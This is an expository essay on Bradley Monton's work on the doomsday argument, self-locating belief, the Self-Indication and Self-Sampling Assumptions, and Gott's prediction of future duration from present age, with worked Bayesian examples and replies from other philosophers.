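# Bradley Monton on the Doomsday Argument and Self-Locating Probability

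## The doomsday argument and Monton's papers on it

The doomsday argument starts from each person's place in the order of human births and concludes that humanity is more likely to die out soon than the ordinary evidence about wars, epidemics and asteroids suggests. According to Nick Bostrom (2002), in *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias*, the physicist Brandon Carter found the argument first but did not publish it, and the philosopher John Leslie was the first to set it out clearly in print, in 1989. Bostrom thinks the argument fails, but also that people tend to dismiss it for bad reasons. Bradley Monton, then a philosopher at the University of Kentucky, wrote five papers on this argument and its relatives between 2001 and 2006, two alone and three with colleagues. They all concern what a person may infer about the world from facts about her own place in it.

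The argument uses credences, which are degrees of belief in propositions, written as numbers between 0 and 1. Someone who is 80% confident of rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. Her prior is her credence before she takes a piece of evidence into account, and her posterior is her credence afterwards. Bayesians model belief this way and get from the prior to the posterior by conditionalization. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, a person who becomes certain of E, and of nothing else, should make her new credence in A equal to her old credence in A given E.

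An urn shows how this works. A fair coin has decided whether the urn holds 10 names or 1,000, and you know that yours is among them either way. Your prior for 10 names is 1/2. Someone draws a name at random and it is yours. With 10 names in the urn the chance of that was 1/10, and with 1,000 it was 1/1,000. Bayes's theorem, which gives the credence in a hypothesis given the evidence, has you multiply each prior by the matching chance and then divide by the total:

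P(10 names | my name) = (1/2 × 1/10) / (1/2 × 1/10 + 1/2 × 1/1,000) = 100/101 ≈ 0.99

The draw has made you nearly sure that the urn is the small one. Nobody disputes this.

The evidence in the doomsday argument is more unusual because it is self-locating, meaning that it concerns who, where or when you are rather than what the world as a whole is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) illustrates the difference with a case from the philosopher John Perry. An amnesiac named Rudolf Lingens is lost in the Stanford library. He reads a biography of Rudolf Lingens and a detailed account of the library, but he still does not know who or where he is. Your birth rank, which is your position in the order of all human births, is also a self-locating fact. You could read a complete register of births, past and future, and not know which entry was yours.

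### The argument in numbers

Monton (2002), in *The Doomsday Argument Without Knowledge of Birth Rank*, presents the argument with figures that come from Bostrom (2001), in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*. Suppose there are only two possibilities for the number of humans who will ever have lived. On H1 the total is 200 billion, and on H2 it is 200 trillion. You have thought about nuclear war, asteroids and the rest, and you are fairly hopeful:

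P(H1) = 0.05

P(H2) = 0.95

Now take into account R, the fact that you are roughly the 60 billionth human. The doomsayer treats you like the name that came out of the urn. If there are 200 billion places in the order of births, you had one chance in 200 billion of occupying this one, and if there are 200 trillion, your chance was a thousand times smaller:

P(R | H1) = 1/200 billion = 5 × 10⁻¹²

P(R | H2) = 1/200 trillion = 5 × 10⁻¹⁵

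Multiply each prior by the matching chance:

P(H1) × P(R | H1) = 0.05 × 5 × 10⁻¹² = 2.5 × 10⁻¹³

P(H2) × P(R | H2) = 0.95 × 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ = 4.75 × 10⁻¹⁵

And divide the first product by the sum of the two:

P(H1 | R) = 2.5 × 10⁻¹³ / (2.5 × 10⁻¹³ + 0.0475 × 10⁻¹³) ≈ 0.98

In terms of odds, you started with 1 to 19 for H1, and the evidence favours H1 by 1,000 to 1, so you end with 1,000 to 19 in its favour. The exact figure of 60 billion hardly matters, since any rank up to 200 billion would have given the same answer.

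Even if H1 is true, 140 billion births are still to come, so doom "soon" could be centuries away. Bostrom considers a world whose population levels off at 12 billion people who live for 80 years each. That makes 150 million births a year, so the 140 billion would last a little over 900 years. The size of the shift depends on the prior. Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, works through the same example and finds that the posterior for the short future is near 1 unless the prior was around one in a thousand or lower. (At exactly one in a thousand, the odds would be about even.) In Bostrom's summary, Leslie claims only that the argument shifts the probability of doom, not that it proves doom is near, and he hopes that people who accept it will work harder to reduce the risks. Real uncertainty ranges over many possible totals, which changes the size of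 the shift, but hypotheses with fewer people still gain probability at the expense of those with more.

The arithmetic is sound and you can choose your own priors, so the argument depends on the two likelihoods, 1/200 billion and 1/200 trillion. These treat your place in history as if it had been drawn by lottery, although no lottery took place. Bostrom calls the principle behind them the Self-Sampling Assumption, or SSA. It says that an observer should reason as though she were a random sample from all the observers in her reference class, which is the set of observers from which she treats herself as drawn.

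Bostrom supports it with two thought experiments. In the first, a dungeon has a hundred cells, ninety of them blue on the outside and ten red, with one prisoner in each. A prisoner who cannot see the outside of his cell should surely have a credence of 0.9 in blue, and if all the prisoners bet that way, ninety of them will win. But those prisoners do not know which cell they are in, whereas we know our birth rank quite well, so Bostrom adds a second case. A machine creates one observer in cell 1 and then tosses a fair coin. On tails it stops, and on heads it fills cells 2 to 100 as well. Bostrom suggests that your credence in tails should be 1/2 before you know your cell number and, as with the urn, should rise to 100/101 if you find that you are in cell 1. This means you still treat yourself as a random sample after learning which sample you are. The doomsday argument depends much more on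 this second case than on the first, and the second is the one its critics do not accept.

Bostrom illustrates an awkward consequence of SSA with Eve, who wonders whether she will conceive. If she does, she will have billions of descendants, and if she doesn't, she and Adam will be the only humans who ever live. Biologically, her chance of conceiving is about one half. Under SSA, though, it would be an extraordinary coincidence for her to be among the first two of billions of humans, so she should consider the chance negligible. Bostrom grants that this is counterintuitive, but argues that SSA does not have the worst implications that such cases seem to show.

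The choice of reference class raises another problem. In an example of Olum's, God tosses a coin and creates ten humans in rooms 1 to 10 on heads, or the same ten humans plus 990 chimpanzees in further rooms on tails. You are a human in one of the first ten rooms. SSA makes heads nearly certain if chimpanzees belong to your reference class, but leaves its probability at 1/2 if they do not. So you need a view about the intellectual capacity of chimpanzees, even though you already know that you are not one. The doomsday argument faces the same problem with any remote descendants who may be very unlike us. Bostrom himself suggests that the class of all observers may be too broad.

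### Existing as evidence

In the earlier urn example, your name was certain to be inside. If the organisers had instead filled the urn with 10 or 1,000 names picked at random from a pool of a million that included yours, the larger urn would be a hundred times more likely to contain your name. But if your name were inside, a single draw from the larger urn would be a hundred times less likely to pick it. The chance that your name is put in and then drawn is therefore one in a million for either size, so seeing it drawn should leave your probability for each size at 1/2.

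Olum builds a pair of imaginary experiments on this contrast, with subjects in numbered rooms in place of names, and argues that being born is like coming out of the pool. Existing at all is then evidence. This is the Self-Indication Assumption, or SIA: the fact that you exist favours hypotheses on which there are many observers. Made precise, it has you multiply each prior by the number of observers on that hypothesis. With Monton's figures:

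H1: 0.05 × 200 billion = 10 billion

H2: 0.95 × 200 trillion = 190 trillion

These weights stand at 1 to 19,000, so before you consider your birth rank, your credence in H1 should be only about 0.00005. Then you learn R, which favours H1 by 1,000 to 1 just as before. The odds become 1,000 to 19,000, which is 1 to 19, and

P(H1 | I exist, and R) = 1/(1 + 19) = 0.05

This is the prior you started with. The result does not depend on the choice of figures, because SIA multiplies the weight of a hypothesis with N observers by N, SSA multiplies it by 1/N, and the product is 1. The cancellation requires SIA to weight hypotheses in proportion to their number of observers; a weaker preference for populous worlds would leave some of the doomsday shift in place. For the same reason, the probability of heads is 1/2 whether or not Olum's chimpanzees count, provided that you use the same reference class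 in both steps.

Monton calls this "Dieks's reply", after a 1992 paper by the philosopher Dennis Dieks, and also credits it to Olum, to Kopf, Krtouš and Page, and to Bartha and Hitchcock. Kopf, Krtouš and Page (1994), in *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?*, derive the cancellation for any distribution over N and illustrate it with a short road and a long road. If you choose a house at random from all the houses on both roads, and it turns out to be the seventh from the north end, you have learned nothing about which road it is on, because each road has exactly one seventh house. Likewise, there is one 60 billionth human on H1 and one on H2. Bartha and Hitchcock, in *No One Knows the Date or the Hour* (1999), accept the doomsday argument's claim that, given that we exist, our existing now favours an earlier end. But they argue that the bare fact of our existence favours a later one, and that in simple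 cases the two effects cancel.

Dieks (2001), in *The Probability of Doom*, calls the doomsday argument "formally valid, but ineffective", because it relates posteriors to priors without specifying what either should be. Dieks (2007), in *Reasoning about the future*, insists that his own cancellation does not rely on SIA. He holds that if we forgot the date, our credences about doom would change drastically, and learning it again would change them back. Bostrom is unpersuaded and describes Dieks as "a closet supporter of SIA" in a note on the Anthropic Preprint Archive's *The Doomsday Argument* page.

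Much of this dispute is about what the 0.05 was a credence in. Kopf and colleagues distinguish the probability that human history has N people from the probability that it has N people and you are one of them. If 0.05 is the second probability, the doomsday shift applies in full. If it is the first, taking your existence into account cancels the shift. They think the first is more basic, and it is surely closer to what anyone estimates by studying asteroids and warheads. But they admit that this makes the doomsday argument unnecessary without refuting it.

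Leslie had already considered this reply and rejected it because, in his view, it treats us as if we had once been immaterial souls hoping for bodies, with better chances the more bodies there were. Olum answers that the doomsayer needs a stranger assumption. For you to be like the name that was certain to be in the urn, you would have to exist however the coin fell, even though most of the other people in the larger world would not. SIA at least lets everyone reason the same way. Olum also points to an odd jump in credence. Suppose tails produces ten billion people and heads produces N. Without SIA, your credence in heads before you know your room is 1/2 for every N from one upwards, but zero at N = 0. With SIA, it declines smoothly to zero as N falls. The jump seems less damaging than the asymmetry, because a defender of SSA can say that a world with one observer differs in kind from a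 world with none.

Bostrom's objection to SIA is the thought experiment of the presumptuous philosopher, who settles a question of physics by counting observers. Whether the objection succeeds greatly affects the probability we should give to a short future. With the same priors and the same birth rank, that probability is 0.98 under SSA alone and 0.05 under SSA together with SIA.

### Monton's five papers

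The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott developed his own doomsday argument, which starts from how long humanity has already lasted. Monton and Kierland explain in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age* that Gott's argument fixes the prior itself. Carter and Leslie instead adjust whatever prior one starts with, always towards an earlier end.

Monton wrote on both arguments, and on the puzzles about self-locating belief that lie behind them:

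- Monton and Roush (2001), in *Gott's Doomsday Argument*, ask whether Gott can really forecast the lifetime of the human race from its age so far.
- Monton (2002), in *Sleeping Beauty and the forgetful Bayesian*, asks what a woman who wakes without knowing what day it is should believe about a coin toss, and whether forgetting can by itself justify a change of credence.
- Monton, in the paper that supplied the figures above, which the *Philosophical Quarterly* published in 2003, asks whether the Carter-Leslie argument still works for someone who has no idea of her birth rank, and whether that rescues SIA from Bostrom's objection.
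- Kierland and Monton (2005), in *Minimizing Inaccuracy for Self-Locating Beliefs*, ask what a person should believe after losing track of where or when she is, if her aim is to keep the expected error of her credences as small as possible.
- Monton and Kierland, in their 2006 paper on present age, ask when the age of a thing is evidence of how much longer it will last.

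## Whether the doomsday argument needs knowledge of birth rank

SIA cancels the doomsday shift for people who know roughly where they come in the order of births. Bostrom's objection to it concerns people who do not. Bostrom (2002), in *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, another chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, imagines that by the year 2100 physicists have narrowed the search for a theory of everything down to two candidates. If T1 is true, the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and if T2 is true, it contains a trillion trillion trillion. Theoretical considerations favour neither, so the physicists have a credence of 1/2 in each and prepare a simple experiment to decide. Nobody knows her birth rank among all the observers in the cosmos, even approximately. A presumptuous philosopher who accepts SIA then tells the physicists not to bother. She multiplies each prior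 by the number of observers:

T1: 0.5 × 10²⁴

T2: 0.5 × 10³⁶

T2, she announces, is already a trillion times more likely than T1.

Running the experiment anyway would hardly change her mind. In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006), the statistician Radford Neal points out that the chance of fraud, incompetence or a fluke is surely much greater than one in a trillion. Even if such an experiment wrongly went against T2 only once in a million times, she would still favour T2 by a million to one after a result against it.

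Bostrom does not think the case is far-fetched, because if there are intelligent aliens, we already do not know our absolute birth ranks. Darren Bradley's *Bayesianism and Self-Locating Beliefs* (2007) gives a present-day example. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the universe branches at every measurement and so contains vastly more observers than on rival interpretations. SIA would make us almost certain of many worlds without any evidence from physics. Bostrom concludes that SIA looks attractive only alongside the doomsday argument. Without a known birth rank to offset it, SIA is just a bias towards populous worlds, and he thinks we should reject it.

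Olum accepts the philosopher's conclusion. If a single agreed theory implied many universes, some a trillion times larger than others, everyone would expect to be in a large one, and he thinks we should reason the same way about rival theories. But he adds that perhaps the physicists should not have started with a credence of 1/2 in each theory. If a stranger promises you $10 tomorrow for a dollar today, you refuse, and you still refuse if he promises $10 million. Your credence that he will pay must therefore fall at least as fast as the promise grows. Perhaps a theory's prior should likewise fall in proportion to the size of the universe it implies. SIA would then only make the two theories about equally probable.

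Monton objects that this changes the example, in which the physicists are indifferent before they consider SIA. Olum has to accept the philosopher's position in the example as Bostrom tells it. Monton agrees with Bostrom that this position is "completely unreasonable", but he denies that SIA leads to it.

### An address in place of a birth rank

Bostrom had argued that the doomsday argument could not cancel SIA's preference for T2. His reason was that, without an absolute birth rank, we may be able to infer from our early place within our species what share of species die young, but not how many observers there are altogether.

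Monton replies that other facts can do the job of a birth rank. You need a property that you know you have, and the number of people you expect to have it must be the same on both hypotheses. His example, which he labels k, is the property of being the only person at 323 Main Street in Lexington, Kentucky, during one particular minute on the afternoon of April 9, 2002. When the minute is over he has learned two things:

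K: someone has property k.

M: I have property k.

K describes the world and M is self-locating, so he takes them one at a time. Writing P* for his credences before he learned K, he needs

P*(K | H1) = P*(K | H2)

If K were more likely on one hypothesis, learning it would already favour that hypothesis, and any later shift would be hard to interpret. To make K equally likely on both, Monton stipulates that H1 (200 billion humans ever) and H2 (200 trillion) agree about how many people are on Earth during that minute. One reason he gives is that if they disagreed, checking the population figures could in principle refute one of them. The other is that they are hypotheses about when humanity ends, so they should differ only about the long-term future. Learning K therefore leaves his credence in H1 at 0.05.

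Next comes M. Exactly one person has k on either hypothesis, and by SSA Monton should reason as if he were a random human:

P(M | H1) = 1/200 billion

P(M | H2) = 1/200 trillion

These are the likelihoods that the birth rank gave, so Bayes's theorem again takes the credence in H1 from 0.05 to 0.98.

Neal makes the same point more generally. He says a birth rank serves only to define a set of people whose size you know and to which you know you belong. In his example, you live in a Himalayan village of about 100 people, which visitors tell you is the highest in the world. You think the world's population is equally likely to be a few million or a few billion. By SSA, you should now cut the odds of a few billion by a factor of a thousand, because you would be that much less likely to be among the 100 people who live highest. Neal finds this absurd and counts it against doomsday reasoning.

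### The two shifts applied to the physicists

To apply his argument to Bostrom's example, Monton specifies that T1 and T2 agree about the number of observers in some region of spacetime. As before, he thinks this is legitimate because we can choose a region where a count would refute one of the theories if they disagreed. M is now the fact that you are the one observer at a particular spot in that region.

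| | T1 | T2 |
|---|---|---|
| Physicists' credence | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SIA multiplies by the number of observers | 10²⁴ | 10³⁶ |
| SSA multiplies by the chance of being the one at this spot | 10⁻²⁴ | 10⁻³⁶ |
| Product | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The physicists keep their probability at 1/2 and run their experiment. On Monton's account, the philosopher erred by taking her existence into account but ignoring everything she knew about where she was.

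Monton does not say what this would mean for someone who accepts SSA and rejects SIA. Such a person would leave out the second row and favour T1 by a trillion to one, also without an experiment. If Monton's reasoning is right, accepting SSA alone is as presumptuous as accepting SIA alone.

### Replies to Monton

Bostrom answers in a note on the Anthropic Preprint Archive's page *The Doomsday Argument*. He says that everyone comes from some planet or region, so if the argument worked, everyone would have a reason to favour T1, whatever their particular evidence.

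This rests on the sound principle that evidence you were bound to get whichever theory is true cannot favour either. Whether Monton violates it depends on how he picks the region. Bradley's dissertation gives a small example in which a fair coin decides whether one person exists or two. If you learn that you are person 1, your credence in the smaller world rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and if you learn that you are person 2, it falls to zero. You had a 3/4 chance of being person 1, and 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2, so your expected credence stays at 1/2. Monton's minute in Lexington is similar, because a person born in the distant future would not find himself in it and would know that H1 was false. Bradley contrasts this with a "moving goalposts" version, in which you define both hypotheses by adding a few people to your own birth rank, whatever it is. You could then never have turned out to be one of the extra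 people, so your credence does not shift.

Bradley does not direct this point at Monton, but it seems to be the real danger in the physicists' case. If observers anywhere may insist that both theories include their own region, nobody ever turns out to live in a region that exists only on T2. Monton could answer, though his paper does not, that T1 and T2 might specify in advance which regions are inhabited. Observers in the extra regions of T2 would then know that T1 was false. As Mogensen (2019) puts it in *Doomsday rings twice*, you were certain to be somewhere, but you might not have been here. This answer works only if the theories are that specific, and nothing in Bostrom's story suggests that they are.

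Bradley (2005), in *No doomsday argument without knowledge of birth rank*, defends Bostrom differently. He argues that Monton's version contains implicit knowledge of birth rank and depends on it. Richmond (2007), in *Doomsday, Bishop Ussher and Simulated Worlds*, describes his example. Suppose you learn that there was a 500th president of the United States. The country has had a new president about every five years, so the 500th would take office more than two thousand years from now, and the news would favour H2. Being the 500th president therefore cannot serve as k. The property k must be one that someone has even in the smaller population, so when you learn you have k, you also learn that you are among the first 200 billion humans, which is all the original argument needed.

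Bradley seems to be right about Lexington, so Monton's title is too strong. But Monton wanted to apply the argument to the physicists' case, where the objection is weaker. As Mogensen observes, the extra observers on T2 could be anywhere in space and time, not just in our future, so the philosopher can know exactly where she is without knowing whether she was born before them.

Richmond adds an objection adapted from a parody by Timothy Chambers. In the parody, a short past makes our place in history less surprising, just as a short future does, so perhaps we should suspect that humanity began recently, as Bishop Ussher did when he dated the Creation to 4004 BC. Richmond thinks the parody fails against Carter and Leslie, whose argument starts from evidence about how many people have already lived, but Monton has given up that evidence. Suppose two hypotheses agree about the present but differ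 about the past, so that one implies a thousand times as many humans in total. Under SSA, you are a thousand times more likely to be the one person at 323 Main Street if the past was short. Monton must therefore either bring in archaeology, which reveals his birth rank, or accept an argument that favours a short past just as it favours a short future. Monton does stipulate that his hypotheses agree on how many people have lived so far, but Richmond says no evidence requires this.

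Monton could accept the argument for a short past, although he does not say so. The longer past has a thousand times as many observers, so SIA cancels the argument's effect, and his beliefs about prehistory go back to whatever the other evidence supports. The bias remains only for people who use SSA without SIA. Adelstein (2024), in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, argues against them with a similar case, in which archaeologists find strong evidence of quadrillions of prehistoric humans just like us, and a philosopher tells them that their data must be wrong because otherwise we would be unlikely to have been born so late.

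### If the larger universe has more people like you

Monton's cancellation requires the same number of people to have k on both theories. Suppose instead that n₁ people have k on T1 and n₂ on T2. SSA makes your chance of being one of them n₁/10²⁴ on T1 and n₂/10³⁶ on T2, and SIA multiplies these by 10²⁴ and 10³⁶. The totals cancel, as Neal shows for any reference class that includes everyone with your evidence. From equal priors, the odds of T2 to T1 are then n₂ to n₁. If T2 has twice as many people with k, you should favour it by two to one. If it has a trillion times as many, the odds are a trillion to one and the philosopher is right.

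The problem lies in K. Although there is only one 323 Main Street in Lexington, the chance that the universe contains a Lexington at all, with someone like you in it, may depend on how big the universe is. Exact copies of you are not a serious worry. On Neal's rough estimate, there are about 10 to the power of 30 billion possible sets of human memories, so even 10³⁶ observers are far too few to make a second person with your memories likely.

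Neal would replace both SSA and SIA with full non-indexical conditioning, in which you condition on everything you know, including all your memories, but only in the form "someone in the universe has these memories". Let ε be the tiny chance that any given observer has exactly your memories. Then the chance that someone has them is about ε × 10²⁴ on T1 and ε × 10³⁶ on T2. This favours T2 by a trillion to one, without SIA or any reference class. In the doomsday case, H1 and H2 share the same history up to now, so someone with your memories is equally likely to exist on both, and your credence in H1 stays at 0.05.

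Monton's reply therefore depends on what the physicists' credence of 1/2 already takes into account. If it includes the fact that Earth and its people exist, K cannot move it any further and the two shifts cancel as he says. If it reflects only the theoretical considerations, K is new evidence, and the trillion-to-one preference for T2 comes back. Bostrom's telling suggests that it reflects only the theory, and in that case Monton has not rescued SIA. (SSA without SIA then leaves the physicists at 1/2, because K favours T2 by as much as M favours T1.)

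But some preferences of this kind may be reasonable. Neal considers a real theory of Marochnik's, on which Earth-like planets form only in a narrow zone of the galaxy. Suppose the zone holds one star in a hundred, and a rival theory, on which these planets form everywhere, is equally plausible. Neal's rule favours the rival by 100 to 1 until we learn that the sun is in the zone, where both theories allow the same number of planets. Then the odds return to even. To check this, he imagines that every star also has a few minds living in its atmosphere. The ones in our sun notice a planet with people on it. Unless they know where the sun is, they should count this against Marochnik's theory by 100 to 1, just as an ordinary observer would, and they should return to even odds once they locate the sun. They have the same data as us, so we should presumably agree with them. Neal compares this to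 finding a fish in an acidic lake, which doesn't help us tell whether the species lives only in acidic lakes, because the fish could be there either way.

This supports SIA's result when theories differ about how densely observers occur. The physicists in Bostrom's example disagree about the size of the universe, and Neal thinks no clear conclusion follows in that case.

Adelstein accepts the philosopher's conclusion, as Olum does, but tries to make it less alarming. Adelstein argues that nobody should be as confident as the philosopher, because nobody should be certain of SIA. If your credence in SIA is 0.9, and your credence in T2 if SIA is false is 1/2, your credence in T2 should be about 0.95. Adelstein also argues that SIA only makes us confident about past events that led to many people, much as present traces make us confident that Caesar crossed the Rubicon, whereas rejecting SIA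 distorts predictions. Suppose a bomb will end a populous and otherwise safe world only if a random number between 1 and 50 comes up 47. Without SIA, Adelstein says, one should expect 47. This comparison seems to favour SIA, but it doesn't make the philosopher's trillion-to-one odds more believable.

### Doomsday from importance

Mogensen calls Monton's reply "partially convincing" because it threatens to revive the doomsday argument. If knowing where you are has already cancelled SIA's preference for large populations, nothing seems left to cancel the doomsday shift when you then learn your birth rank. Mogensen answers that learning your birth rank causes no second shift, because your location already implies that you come before everyone who would exist only if H2 is true. Given that, in Monton's figures, your chance of being the 60 billionth human is one in 200 billion on both hypotheses.

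Mogensen thinks another fact about us does produce a second shift. Carl Sagan called our era a "time of perils", in which humanity can destroy itself but has not yet secured its future by spreading to other planets. People alive now may therefore be unusually important, meaning that they can make a larger expected difference to the value of human history than almost anyone else. Suppose 10 billion people live through this period and nobody else is as important. They make up 10% of all humans if there will only ever be 100 billion, and 0.01% if there will be 100 trillion. By SSA, finding that you are one of them raises a credence of 5% in the smaller total to about 98%. Mogensen argues that SIA cannot cancel this shift without double counting, and that knowing only "I am here now" does not tell you how important you are. He leans towards avoiding the conclusion by becoming much less confident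 that we can affect the long-run future.

That may be unnecessary, because his own figures seem to undermine the argument. By his account, you can infer from your location that you are among the 100 billion people who exist on either hypothesis. Ten billion of them are important, so your chance of being important is 1/10 whichever total is right, and learning that you are important should not change your credence in either hypothesis. This holds even if your location does not reveal whether you are important, as long as all the important people live in the part of history that the two hypotheses share.

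## Whether the age of humanity predicts how long it will last

Gott's version of the doomsday argument needs only humanity's age. Gott (1997), in *A grim reckoning*, traces it to a holiday in 1969, when he visited the Berlin Wall and wondered how long it would last. The Wall was eight years old, and he had no special knowledge of East-West relations. Nothing about the Wall had determined when he visited, so he assumed that he was seeing it at a random point in its lifetime. This meant there was a 50% chance that he was seeing it during the middle half of its lifetime. At the start of the middle half, the Wall's future would be three times as long as its past, and at the end it would be a third as long. He therefore gave the Wall a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it fell 20 years later.

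For the general rule, let t be a thing's present age and T its total lifetime. If you observe it at a random point, the fraction t/T is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1, so there is a 95% chance that

0.025 < t/T < 0.975

This puts T between 40/39 and 40 times t. Subtract the age, and the future lies between 1/39 of t and 39 times t. In the same way, for any number Y,

P(future is at least Y × t) = 1/(1 + Y)

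So everything has a 50% chance of continuing for at least as long as it has already existed, and a 10% chance of continuing for at least nine times that long.

Gott takes our species to be about 200,000 years old, so his rule gives it between about 5,100 and 7.8 million more years with 95% confidence. Monton and Kierland point out that this may cheer some people up. If you think humanity has almost no chance of lasting a million years in total, Gott's rule raises that chance to one in five. It also puts the chance of extinction within the next century at only about 1 in 2,000.

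This reassurance depends on measuring humanity's age in years. Gott has also applied the rule to births. Olum reports that, with about 70 billion people born so far, the rule predicts between 1.8 billion and 2.7 trillion more. At today's birth rate, we would reach the lower limit in little more than a decade. The philosopher Elliott Sober, in *An Empirical Critique of Two Versions of the Doomsday Argument*, observes that we cannot be at a random point both in time and in the order of births unless births are spread evenly over history, which they are not.

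In *Space Longevity*, Gott also applies the rule to human spaceflight, which was 32 years old when he published the argument in 1993. Under the rule, spaceflight would last between 10 months and 1,248 more years. He thinks we should settle Mars while we still can, because "sooner or later something will get us if we stay on one planet" (quoted in Centauri Dreams' *Odds on the Human Future*, 2007).

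### Monton's change of mind

Monton and Roush made four objections to all this in 2001:

- The predictions that follow from Gott's argument are weaker than one might think.
- The argument assumes, illegitimately, that the human race will not last forever.
- Some versions of it are incompatible with conditionalization.
- It refutes itself.

The formula certainly leaves no room for an endless future, since 1/(1 + Y) shrinks to zero as Y grows.

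In January 2005 Monton added a comment to the paper's archive page, saying that he now thought Gott's argument "mostly right". He thought it reasonable, without other information, to predict how much longer something will last from its present age, as Gott does. That April he and Kierland posted their defence of Gott, which was published in 2006.

Monton and Kierland begin with a visit to Geyser Intergalactic Park. You know that geysers start and stop, but you have no idea how long they last. According to the signs, one geyser has been shooting for 10 minutes and another for years. You wouldn't be surprised if the first stopped while you watched, but you would be amazed at your luck in catching the end of the second. Before reading the signs, you would have made the same guess about how much longer each would last. Monton and Kierland call this change a "Gott-like shift", in which a greater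 age leads you to expect a longer future.

Getting Gott's numbers out of this takes a prior for the total lifetime T. Gott, in reply to critics, had adopted the Jeffreys prior, which is proportional to 1/T. It gives every tenfold range the same probability, so a lifetime of 1 to 10 minutes is as likely as one of 10 to 100 minutes, or of one to ten million. Now take the 10-minute geyser. If you arrived at a random point in its lifetime, the chance of finding it at that age is also proportional to 1/T, provided that T is more than 10. Multiply the two:

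P(T | age 10) ∝ 1/T × 1/T = 1/T²

For the probabilities to add up to 1, you have to multiply this by 10, and then

P(T is at least x minutes) = 10/x

Gott's 95% interval for the total runs from 10.26 to 400 minutes. The formula gives this interval a probability of 10/10.26 − 10/400 = 0.975 − 0.025 = 0.95.

Gott's main argument for the Jeffreys prior was that its results agree with the assumption of a random observation time. Monton and Kierland find this circular and prefer an argument from the physicist E. T. Jaynes. Suppose you misread the sign, and it really says 10 years. If you know nothing about geysers, you should keep the numbers in your prediction and change "minutes" to "years". Your prediction also shouldn't depend on whether you came on a Monday or a Tuesday. Jaynes proved that only the Jeffreys prior satisfies both requirements. The first requirement largely determines the prior's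 form. If w is the prior density, stretching all durations by a factor α must leave its form unchanged, so w(αT) = w(T)/α, and 1/T has this property.

There are infinitely many tenfold ranges, so their equal probabilities cannot add up to 1. Monton and Kierland are not worried by this, because the posterior does add up to 1 and because the mathematician Alfréd Rényi developed axioms that allow such priors. Olum thinks the prior has a deeper problem, which remains even if it is cut off at 10 to the power of 5,000,000 years, as Gott suggests. That cutoff leaves about five million tenfold ranges, and the Berlin Wall's plausible lifetimes, from one year to 100,000 years, take up five of them. The prior would therefore put the chance of a lifetime in that span at one in a million on the day the Wall went up, which nobody believed in 1961.

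Monton and Kierland also deal with a worry about conditionalization. Gott goes back to the Jeffreys prior every time he applies the rule, whereas a Bayesian should carry her last posterior forward. Suppose you wait by the younger geyser for another 10 minutes and it is still shooting. Applied afresh, the rule gives a 95% chance that it will stop between minute 20.51 and minute 800. The alternative is to take your probabilities from minute 10 and rule out the cases where it has already stopped:

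| The geyser stops | Probability at minute 10 | Probability if still shooting at minute 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Between minutes 10 and 20 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Between minutes 20 and 20.51 | 0.0125 | 0.025 |
| Between minutes 20.51 and 800 | 0.475 | 0.95 |
| After minute 800 | 0.0125 | 0.025 |

Half the probability has been ruled out, so the remaining probabilities double and the two methods agree. They always agree, because the chance of lasting x minutes was 10/x and the chance of lasting 20 was 10/20, and dividing the first by the second gives 20/x. This answers the third objection from 2001 for the version of the argument that starts from the Jeffreys prior.

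### Weddings, tour buses and old age

Gott himself warns wedding guests not to predict, a minute after the vows, that the marriage will be over within 39 minutes, because they came precisely to see a special point in the marriage. Monton and Kierland think the reason is, more exactly, that the guests know they are at the beginning. Suppose a park ranger takes you to see a geyser at a different kind of special point, the one moment when it shoots purple liquid. You have no idea whether that moment comes early or late in the geyser's existence, so its age is as informative as ever.

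They compare it to a bus tour of geysers. You know that either all geysers last an hour or all last for years, but you don't know which. If the bus takes you to watch a geyser start and leaves after a few minutes, you learn nothing about how long geysers last, because you would have seen those few minutes either way. But if the bus happens to pass a geyser that is only a few minutes old, that is evidence that geysers last an hour, because a random moment in an hour is much more likely to be that early than a random moment in a span of years.

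Even if you come across a minute-old marriage by chance, you should not give it a 50% chance of ending in the next minute, because you know things about marriages that the Jeffreys prior leaves out. Still, a couple who have been together for years will probably outlast a couple who married a few weeks ago, so a longer past predicts a longer future, as in Gott's argument, though the numbers differ. With other priors, a longer past predicts a shorter future. After infancy, for example, the older a person is, the fewer years she can expect to have left. Even the prior for a geyser's lifetime should have an upper limit, since the sun will not last forever. Monton and Kierland concede that Jaynes's argument, "a beautiful result", does not typically apply in practice.

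Monton and Kierland concede a good deal here, because on their account age bears on the future only through a prior, and in most cases the prior should come from evidence. They can fairly say that Gott meant this all along, because he excludes cases where we have data on longevity. The physicist Carlton Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, had read him as offering a universal rule and easily made it look silly, since it would give a woman celebrating her 50th birthday one chance in three of living past 150. Monton and Kierland call this reading uncharitable, but Gott invited it by applying the rule to his own lifespan when he was 46, which gave an upper limit of 1,806 more years.

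### Sober's demand for data

Sober objects that the assumption of a random observation time is an empirical claim that we should test before relying on it. He thinks Gott's successes are poor tests because the intervals are so wide. It is like checking that a coin is fair by seeing whether 100 tosses produce between 1 and 99 heads. The rule also makes sharper predictions. The Soviet Union was about 50 years old in 1969, so if it was a typical case, one in forty repressive regimes of that age should collapse within 1.3 years and another one in forty should last more than another 1,950 years. Sober doubts that so many would last that long, and his doubt seems reasonable.

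The rule implies that older species will tend to outlast younger ones. Sober counters with the work of the biologist Leigh Van Valen, who found that within various groups of organisms, a genus or family's chance of dying out does not depend on how long it has existed. Van Valen explained this by suggesting that species must keep adapting just to hold their own in a changing environment, like the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who runs to stay in the same place. Sober admits that the evidence is about genera and families. But if species behave the same way, the 200,000 years humans have existed don't help predict how much longer we will last.

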